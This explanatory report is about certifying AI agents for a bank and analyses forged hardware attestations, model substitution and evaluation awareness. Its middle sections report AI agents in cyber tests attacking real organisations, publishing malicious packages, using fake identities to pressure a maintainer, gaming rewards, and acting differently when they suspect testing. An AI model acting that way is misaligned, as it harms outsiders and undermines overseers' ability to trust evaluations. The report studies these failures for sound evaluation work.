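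*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports losses of about 10 percent on one Nvidia GPU and 26 percent on the much faster B300, using the same serving software. The B300's calculations hardly slowed. The delay came from moving data between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, because protection forces transfers to run one after another instead of overlapping with other work. A faster GPU loses proportionally more because it spends more of its time waiting for these transfers. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also identified these transfers as an important source of delay.

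Schnabl and colleagues also noted that protected GPUs couldn't work in groups, which limited model size. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a customer on the B300 can now use a protected group of linked GPUs. These papers measured computing speed and didn't test the audit protocol, but they make slowdown a weak argument against using it. The more serious concern is whether the hardware can be trusted.

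### Forged attestations

Anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key can sign a false report that looks exactly like a genuine one. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000. They needed physical access to the server to observe the encrypted traffic between its processor and memory. With the keys, they could produce valid reports for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the actual work outside the protected environment, and recovered other secret keys from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newest chips.

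In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to resist. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also maintains that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used this kind of attack outside research.

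The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company. Asad and colleagues explain that such a customer distrusts the company's software but trusts its staff not to attach probes to the machine. The position is much less reassuring when the party under test owns the machine. A vendor that runs the anti-money-laundering agent in its own server room may have a reason to fake a good result, and has all the physical access it needs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system, but the machine's owner already controls that.

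Schnabl and colleagues say their design resists attackers with physical access, and they expect it to work on Intel's and AMD's chips as well as on Nitro. TEE.fail, published later, contradicts the claim about physical access for Intel's and AMD's chips. A certifier should therefore require testing in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

It would also need a way to confirm where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify the location of their processors, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes attesting to the surrounding platform as well as the virtual machine. These measures help, but they require some trust in the cloud company, which this hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

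Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud company forge attestation reports on AMD servers using only software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD acknowledged the flaw, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates for its main server processors dated November and December 2025, before the disclosure. It also gives the minimum version number a checker should look for in an attestation report, so the bank's software can refuse machines without the update.

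Even that check may fail on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, sold as EPYC Milan. AMD ties a chip's signing key to its firmware version so that outdated firmware can't be reported as current. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only way to extract the secret from which the chip derives those keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a report that the firmware is up to date. A cautious certifier would refuse attestations from this generation of chips.

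Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers and letting each reader decide which attestation to trust. If the bank required all the attestations to agree, a forger would have to defeat every maker's hardware. However, each additional machine holds a copy of the model and the test questions, so a breach of any one machine could leak both.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

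A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same link between model, test and result without relying on a chipmaker. It convinces a checker that a calculation was done correctly while revealing nothing about the secret numbers used in it. For a test of a language model, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to a hash, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
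2. Software translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations.
3. The developer runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy those equations for the stated answers.
4. The checker verifies the proof, which takes far less work than producing it, and never sees the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by South and colleagues that applies zk-SNARKs, a compact type of proof, to evaluations of machine-learning models. They describe proving a model's output this way as orders of magnitude slower than other approaches but give no exact figure. It is slow because the proof has to account for every multiplication the model performs, and a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion for every token. For the 1.8 million tokens in the bank's test suite, the total is about 14 quadrillion multiplications.

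If a proof took 100 times as long as the enclave's 11 days, it would take about three years. This is only a rough guide, because the real factor depends on the method and the hardware, and proving software is improving. For now, trusted hardware looks more practical for a full test of a large model.

A developer could reduce the work by proving only a random sample of answers. If it had secretly used a different model for 10 percent of its answers, a sample of 29 would usually expose this, as with the tests for vetoed failures. The developer would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Otherwise, it could use the right model for only those.

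Like a signature, even a complete proof does not show that a test covers the right cases. A developer could prove that its model scored 97 percent on a test that contained no accented names. The proof also assumes that whatever the agent receives from its tools is correct, so it would still be valid if an outdated sanctions list led the agent to a wrong answer.

### When another company hosts the model

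Many agents use a model that runs on an outside provider's computers. If the bank's agent does, neither the bank nor the certifier has the weights, so neither can hash them. The "model version" in the Trust Certificate is then just a name the provider chose. If the provider puts a different model behind the same name, the bank's code hash stays the same and the certifier's signature remains valid.

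*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution, meaning that a provider covertly uses a different model from the one it advertises and charges for. To save money, a dishonest provider might run a quantised version of the advertised model, or use a cheaper model for only some requests. It might also recognise benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model, so rerunning the certifier's tests wouldn't necessarily reveal the switch.

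Partial substitution can be hard to detect even if the provider doesn't recognise the tests. Suppose the certified model passes 97 percent of scenarios, the cheaper one passes 80 percent, and the provider sends 5 percent of requests to the cheaper one (invented figures). The overall pass rate falls only to about 96 percent, still enough for approval. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, with one request each, an uncertified model would make 500 of them.

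*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect partial substitution from the text of the replies alone. This is difficult because honest providers also differ from one another, for example in how much randomness they allow or which default instructions they add. These choices make all the replies somewhat more or less typical of the model. Partial substitution instead adds some replies that would be unusual for the claimed model under any settings. The test adjusts for the effect on all the replies and then looks for these outliers.

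TokenRhythm Technologies reports that its method, API-TAIL, detected low rates of model substitution with few queries in tests on real replies from commercial services and on mixtures the company constructed. The method appears to need access to the genuine model for comparison, and a bank usually lacks that access if the model is private.

API-TAIL is also designed to ignore changes that a certifier would care about. A provider can rewrite its default instructions without cheating its customers, but the change might cause the bank's agent to start disclosing suspicious activity reports. The bank could pass every substitution test and still run an agent that behaves differently from the one the certifier tested.

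The inference protocol in Attestable Audits is a better solution if the provider cooperates. The provider would run the model in a trusted execution environment and attest to its hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. The bank's software would compare that hash with the one in the certificate and stop if they differed. If the provider also put its default instructions and settings in the attested software, the same check would cover them. The GPU measurements suggest that the overhead would be manageable for providers, though they have little reason to offer this until customers ask.

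Without such an attestation, the bank can require by contract that the provider keep the version fixed and give notice of any change. The certificate should then state that the identity of the model rests on the provider's word. It would also help to separate that from the facts the bank can check for itself, since each mechanism leaves something different open:

| Mechanism | What the bank can establish | What remains open |
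|---|---|---|
| Hash | Its file is identical to the one the certificate refers to | Whether the file is any good, and anything left out of the hash |
| Certifier's signature | Someone with the certifier's key signed this exact document | Whether the certifier ran the tests and reported them truthfully |
| Independent timestamp | The certificate existed by a certain time | When the tests took place |
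| Public log | Nobody has altered or removed an entry unnoticed | Whether entries are true, and tests that nobody entered |
| Remote attestation signed by a chip | A genuine chip loaded this software | Whether the software works properly, and whether someone has stolen the chip's key |
| Attestable Audits | This model got this result on this test, and a given reply came from that model | Whether the test is relevant, and whether other results went missing |
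| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced these answers, without trust in a chipmaker | Whether the test is relevant and the information from tools is correct |
| Model version name | The provider claims to be using a certain model | Whether it is |
| Substitution test on replies | The replies look typical, or not, of the claimed model | Rare substitutions, and changes to settings or default instructions |

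## Does an agent that passes before release behave the same way afterwards?

Even if the bank's certificate is genuine and the bank runs exactly the agent that passed 97 percent of the certifier's scenarios, that result could be a poor guide to how the agent will work at the bank. Live cases may differ from the tests, for example because some real customers have accented names and none of the invented ones did. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

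More tests don't cure the second problem. Let w be the share of tests that the agent recognises, f₁ its failure rate on those, and f₂ its failure rate on tests that it takes for real work. The certifier observes:

F = w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₂

If an agent recognises 80 percent of the tests and never discloses a suspicious activity report in those, but does so in 5 percent of the others (invented figures), the certifier will measure a disclosure rate of 1 percent. In live use, where the agent takes its work to be real, the rate will be 5 percent. Running ten thousand more scenarios would only make the 1 percent estimate more precise.

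Testing can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests that a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks nobody can be harmed, while a model that realises its own conduct is being tested may behave better.

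### What Anthropic's audits missed

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that across six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

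Anthropic judged at the time that these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had mostly described the internet as part of the exercise, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real.

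Anthropic revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. It had found a fourth incident and now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

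Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run by itself, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan barely moved from about 45 percent. Telling the model outright that the server was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

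In the encouraging example from July, the newest model backed away from its target, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model did so again only about 5 percent of the time. A certifier who runs a scenario once and sees the agent stop could easily be misled in the same way about how often it stops.

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. The length of the runs, which involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the step. The Trust Certificate's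 default limit of 60 seconds per scenario is probably too short to reveal such an effect.

The tests before release had given one faint warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation between earlier training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A certifier with a fixed threshold would probably have passed both versions, because the small difference in average score gave little idea of how far the released version would go in a long, impossible task.

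### The AI Security Institute's July runs

UK AISI found similar conduct in its own tests on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
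|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

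These counts can't be converted directly into a failure rate. AISI explains that most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. A certifier who runs many copies of an agent at once would have to isolate them from each other.

The conditions were unusual as well. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened. AISI hadn't told them to stay off the open internet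 or to avoid deceiving people. It had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

### Does ordinary use differ?

Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. It ran its classifiers over the transcripts of the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. This is reasonable evidence that the released product is protected against this kind of attack, although it comes from the company that sells the product.

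It is less convincing as a claim about overstepping in general. Anthropic also tested its models on software engineering, data engineering and system administration tasks that didn't involve an attack. The models couldn't complete these tasks without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The false murder tip in Philadelphia also came from a routine browsing exercise.

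The bank's agent will never be told to attack anyone, but it will get tasks that it can't properly finish. For example, a manager may want an account opened by five o'clock for a customer who has no valid identity document. A test suite should include some of these tasks and treat stopping as the correct answer.

Stating the limits explicitly also helps. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that it took to be part of the exercise, continued in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, counting those in which it only read data. The figure fell to 23 percent when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a forceful note in the user's turn. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase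 limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the test, which could turn out to be false.

A certifier can test the agent with its safety filters on, as the bank will run it, or with them off, to see what the model might do if they failed. It could reasonably do both, as long as it states on the certificate which tests produced the pass rate.

### Right answers and wrong actions

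Asking an agent what it would do takes less effort than watching it work, but the answers may not match its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point in the July run where Mythos 5 was about to submit its code to the real project. Software had summarised the model's earlier work, as it routinely does when a task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in. The researchers edited this summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model resume work, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it about the situation.

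After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models also attacked frequently in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

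An agent at the bank might therefore answer every question about confidentiality correctly and still disclose a report in the middle of a long case. Passing a question-only scenario is evidence that the agent has knowledge it needs, but it shouldn't count as evidence of how the agent will act.

### Why do newer models attack less?

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July runs on 23 October 2026. They shared transcripts and findings while they worked, so the analyses aren't entirely independent. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*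 (2026) confirms the count of nine runs out of 43 and the conditions of the test.

AISI also built 100 scenarios and tested eight models on them. Each scenario set a cybersecurity task with a stated target and began with a summary of failed attempts, and an automated program simulated the outside world. The first column of figures below gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The second, from a similar simulation in Anthropic's September assessment, gives the share of runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

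| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not included |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not included |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not included |

Newer Claude models clearly do better than Mythos 5 in both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. AISI's own position is more cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement but conclude that they can't tell how much.

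The evidence comes from the models' written reasoning and from questions after each run. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The newer Claude models raised the possibility far more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so a fall in attacks could come from better training, better detection of tests, or both.

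Anthropic's case for training rests partly on a September experiment in which it took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of alignment exercises. It then scored this version for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, running each of 12 scenarios five times. The average was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the half-trained copy. The extra training therefore improved the score by a useful amount. But these were simulated tests too, so the extra exercises could also have made the model better at recognising when someone was checking its behaviour.

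Another finding suggests a real improvement. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were fake, and did less harm when they reached that conclusion. This does not resolve AISI's doubt about models that recognise when their conduct is being tested, because a model could believe its internet access is real and still suspect that it is being tested.

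The simulation may have stopped working as a test of GPT-6 Astra. In 89 percent of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the July incident. They still count its 32 percent as out of scope, because its instructions didn't permit attacks on outsiders, real or simulated.

### What the awareness figures leave out

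Counting only the times a model writes that it suspects a test probably gives too low a figure, because a model needn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an Anthropic finding that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts in the main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

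In a small experiment in Anthropic's September work, researchers interrupted Mythos 5 during its attack on the software repository and asked whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The experiment didn't measure the model's actions, but it is direct evidence that the prospect of being read affects a model's answers.

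A good score can mislead even without awareness, because a pass rate doesn't distinguish restraint from inability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in AISI's simulation. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable successor might get past those obstacles, and delivery rates did rise from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A certifier should therefore record why the agent stopped wherever its reasoning or actions make this clear.

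Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has noted that it is in a simulation. A rough calculation with invented figures supports giving failures more weight than passes. Suppose a safe agent passes 99 percent of scenarios, while an unsafe agent passes every scenario it recognises as a test and half of those it thinks are real. If the unsafe agent recognises 80 percent of the tests, it passes 90 percent overall. One failure then multiplies the odds that an agent is unsafe by ten, while one pass lowers them by only about 9 percent. If the unsafe agent recognised no tests, each pass would roughly halve the odds.

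### When the scoring rule decides

The two columns for Claude Opus 5 show how much the result depends on what the testers count. If a run without the listed conduct counted as a pass, Opus 5 would pass 99 percent of AISI's runs and 69 percent of Anthropic's. Under the Trust Certificate's thresholds, the first result would mean approval and the second rejection. Part of the difference comes from Anthropic's broader list of harmful actions, and some may come from its testing program, which tries to provoke misconduct. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates.

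In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the results as robust.

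The same choice could determine whether an agent is certified. Suppose the bank's agent attempts 300 scenarios. It passes 226 legitimately, fails 14, and in the other 60 finds the expected answer in a file the testers had left accessible.

| Treatment of the 60 runs | Pass rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 286 of 300, or 95.3% | Approved |
| Leave them out | 226 of 240, or 94.2% | Conditional |
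| Count them as failures | 226 of 300, or 75.3% | Rejected |

None of the three is simply correct. Counting the runs as failures is reasonable if the certificate is about conduct, while leaving them out gives a better idea of how well the agent does the work when it can't cheat. A certifier shouldn't choose among them after seeing the results. The certificate should state the rule and the number of runs it affected, since a buyer may care more about the 60 shortcuts than about the percentage.

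### What tests before release have caught

Tests have nevertheless found serious problems before release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. A certifier would hope to find this kind of fault. Nobody can check how the model would have behaved with customers, so the case is better evidence that a test can stop a release than that the test's prediction was correct.

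In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. UK AISI later found that Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the tendency. A certifier that compared these versions would have good reason to examine Mythos Preview more closely, even if it couldn't predict how often any of them would misbehave in use.

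Negative results are harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. UK AISI explains elsewhere that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests measure whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. One success is enough to show that a model can do a given task, but no number of well-behaved runs can prove that it won't misbehave, especially if it may know that someone is watching.

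### Replays of real work

In a replay test, the tester takes the record of a real task, cuts it off just before an important decision and lets the agent continue from there many times. By changing one detail at a time, such as a notice that access isn't permitted, the tester can find out what the decision depends on. The agent also sees a long, untidy history that would be difficult to invent.

Replay results depend heavily on which transcript the tester picks. Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step every time Anthropic gave it the transcript of Mythos 5's attack, but almost never declined when given the one from the internal research model. These replays covered a single turn and began with another model's choices already in place, which is an artificial position for any agent. In full simulations, where it started from scratch, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action 31 percent of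 the time.

The bank could replay last year's difficult customer cases, with names and account details altered, and check the agent's decisions against what its investigators found. These cases would include Vietnamese names without anyone having to think of adding them. Cases the bank missed would need separate attention, since its records would list the wrong answer as the right one.

### Shadow operation and staged release

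In shadow operation, as at the Vietnamese bank, the agent works on live cases but doesn't act on them. The inputs are real, which addresses much of the first problem. Evaluation awareness should also matter less if nothing in the agent's instructions or tools reveals that its output won't be acted on. But the bank can't observe the consequences of actions it doesn't carry out. If the agent proposes asking a customer for another document, the bank doesn't learn how the customer would have replied or what the agent would have done next.

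In a staged release, the agent at first handles only a small share of the work or serves a few users. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should shift from tests before release towards staged deployment, live data and repeated authorisation. Anthropic has restricted access to its most capable models. According to Kumari, it offered Mythos Preview in April only to selected companies and infrastructure providers because the model could find and exploit security flaws, and Mythos 5 remained restricted to selected cybersecurity partners. Restricting access limits misuse, but it doesn't by itself limit what an agent may do on its own initiative.

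The bank could begin with 100 of its 10,000 daily decisions, chosen at random. After 18 days it would have 1,800 results from a representative mix of real cases. If the agent's true failure rate were 2 percent, the bank would expect 36 errors in that time, compared with 3,600 under a full release. Random selection is important because a manager who sent the agent only easy cases would learn little about how it handles the rest, and the harder cases would not be tested until the second stage.

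The first stage can reveal only the errors that somebody notices. A wrongly blocked payment will produce a complaint within hours, but a suspicious transfer that the agent fails to flag will produce none. To catch those misses, the bank would have to keep investigators on the same 100 cases a day for those 18 days and compare their alerts with the agent's, which would use up much of the saving it bought the agent for.

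## When does a certificate stop being valid, and what takes over after release?

Suppose the bank's agent does well in its staged release and takes over all 10,000 daily decisions. Its certificate describes the agent on the day of the tests. After that, developers edit it, the model's provider releases new versions, and the agent collects notes on past cases. Comparing hashes reveals only some of these changes:

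| What changes | Example at the bank | Would a hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider switches to a newer version | Yes if the bank can hash the weights, no if another company hosts the model |
| Code around the model | A developer removes a step where an investigator approves reports | Yes |
| Instructions | A manager rewrites the rule on when to escalate | Only if the certifier hashed the prompt |
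| Tools | A name-search service starts matching spellings differently | Not if the tool's definition stays the same |
| Memory | The agent stores a note that a customer is trustworthy | Yes, but the hash would change with every note |
| Data | The United Nations adds a name to its sanctions list | Yes, but the hash would change with every update |
| Surroundings | The bank starts serving customers in another country | No, there is no file to hash |

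Memory is especially hard to handle, because two identical copies of an agent can behave differently after a month of handling different cases. The certifier could treat memory as another input and include tests in which the stored notes are wrong or planted by an attacker, since it wouldn't be sensible to void the certificate each time the agent writes a note.

### The Trust Certificate's three rules

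A change to the agent's code, model or ontology voids the Trust Certificate. Luong Tuan and Sanyal also have it expire after a maximum age, Δt_max, for which they give no value. It applies only to the agent that the certifier tested and may not be transferred to another. They present all three rules as design requirements and did not test them in the pilot.

Because the certificate is bound to the ontology, it lapses if the limit for cash reports changes and someone updates the ontology. It should lapse, since the tests used the old limit. But if nobody updates the ontology, the certificate remains valid until its expiry date, even though the law has changed.

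The rule against transfer doesn't define when two agents are the same. If a second bank installs identical code with the same model and ontology, all three bound items match, but the second bank's customers, staff and databases differ. Under Saparning's certificate, this would count as a new deployment, because the certificate covers the people and the intended use as well as the software.

Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a recent example of version binding, in which the security firm NCC Group examined 72 claims about a product that controls what AI agents may do. The findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need reassessment. The vendor said the process took under six months. If reassessments took nearly as long, a vendor with quarterly releases would usually be selling a version that nobody had assessed.

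### Who decides that a change is small?

If every change voids the certificate and developers improve their agent often, the current version will rarely be certified. The bank can keep running the certified version while the certifier tests the next one. But if the new version fixes a serious fault, the bank must choose between a certified agent known to miss sanctions matches and an uncertified one that probably doesn't. And if the provider of a hosted model withdraws the old version, the bank can't keep running the certified agent at all.

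The alternative is to exempt small changes, but a small edit can have a large effect. Adding one zero turns a $10,000 limit into a $100,000 limit. Reid and colleagues also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so even tidying a sentence could change how the agent handles unrelated cases.

Exempt changes can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers the pass rate by half a percentage point, no single update looks alarming, but an agent certified at 97 percent ends up at 92. Developers should therefore compare each new version with both the one the certifier tested and the previous one.

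### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers must generally submit a new application when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A predetermined change control plan lets them get some changes approved in advance.

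According to the Federal Register (2024), the plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The agency published final guidance in December 2024 and another final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties.

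For the bank's agent, such a plan might permit updates to the sanctions list and corrections to the rules for converting names. The method might require the developer to rerun the original 300 scenarios along with 59 new ones with accented names, and to install the update only if the agent passes all 59 and does no worse on the original 300. The impact assessment would explain what else a new conversion rule could break. The plan would not cover replacing the model, which would need a new certificate.

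This is better than a general exemption for small changes, because the regulator and the manufacturer agree on which changes qualify before anyone has a deadline to meet. But it relies on the manufacturer to follow the method honestly, and it can't cover a change that nobody foresaw. A certifier could reasonably start with changes to data and ordinary code, whose effects are easier to trace than those of an edited prompt.

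### Withdrawing a certificate early

Saparning gives four grounds for revoking or suspending a certificate before it expires: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds from a regulator. He would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each withdraw authorisation, and would record the withdrawals in public logs. Giving several bodies this power makes it less likely that a dangerous agent stays in service because one of them is slow. He doesn't explain how an operator could appeal, or what happens when an insurer wants to stop an agent that the regulator considers safe.

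Luong Tuan and Sanyal set out no revocation procedure. They leave a public registry of certificates to future work.

Revocation doesn't change the copy of the certificate that a bank already holds, so the signature still matches and the expiry date is still in the future. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may act for whom, therefore requires either a live status check or a recent signed statement that the certificate is still valid. How recent the statement must be depends on the risk. The protocol calls for checks at particular moments, such as when someone initiates a payment or a sanctions list changes.

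### What web browsers learned about revocation

Websites have used signed certificates for decades, and the experience has been discouraging. A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. If someone steals the site's private key, the company that issued the certificate should revoke it. Browsers used to check for revocation by querying that company's server.

Browsers often couldn't reach the server that reports a certificate's status. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a Chrome developer's blog post, gives the example of a Wi-Fi sign-in page that blocks all other traffic. People couldn't have signed in if browsers had required an answer, so browsers ignored the error and accepted the certificate, which is known as soft-fail. The post compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can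 intercept the connection to the website can usually block the status check too.

Chrome's developers planned to push a list of revoked certificates to every browser instead. An attacker would then have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check.

Status checks also reduce privacy, because the issuer learns which sites a person visits. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, says that Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of web certificates, shut down its status service mainly for this reason and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. A certifier that answered a query before every action of the bank's agent would also learn a lot about the bank's business.

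The web industry is now relying more on expiry. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of a web certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. No issuer or browser maker voted against it. According to the ballot, revocation often fails because it depends on several parties acting in time, whereas software enforces expiry dates very reliably. If an issuer should revoke a certificate at a random point in its life but the notice never arrives, the certificate stays usable for another 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 under the new one.

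Issuers can renew web certificates automatically, but a new signature on an agent's certificate means little if the tests behind it are a year old. The ballot addresses a similar problem for web certificates. It also limits how long issuers may reuse evidence that someone controls a domain name, eventually to 10 days. An agent's certificate could likewise carry separate dates for the signature and the tests.

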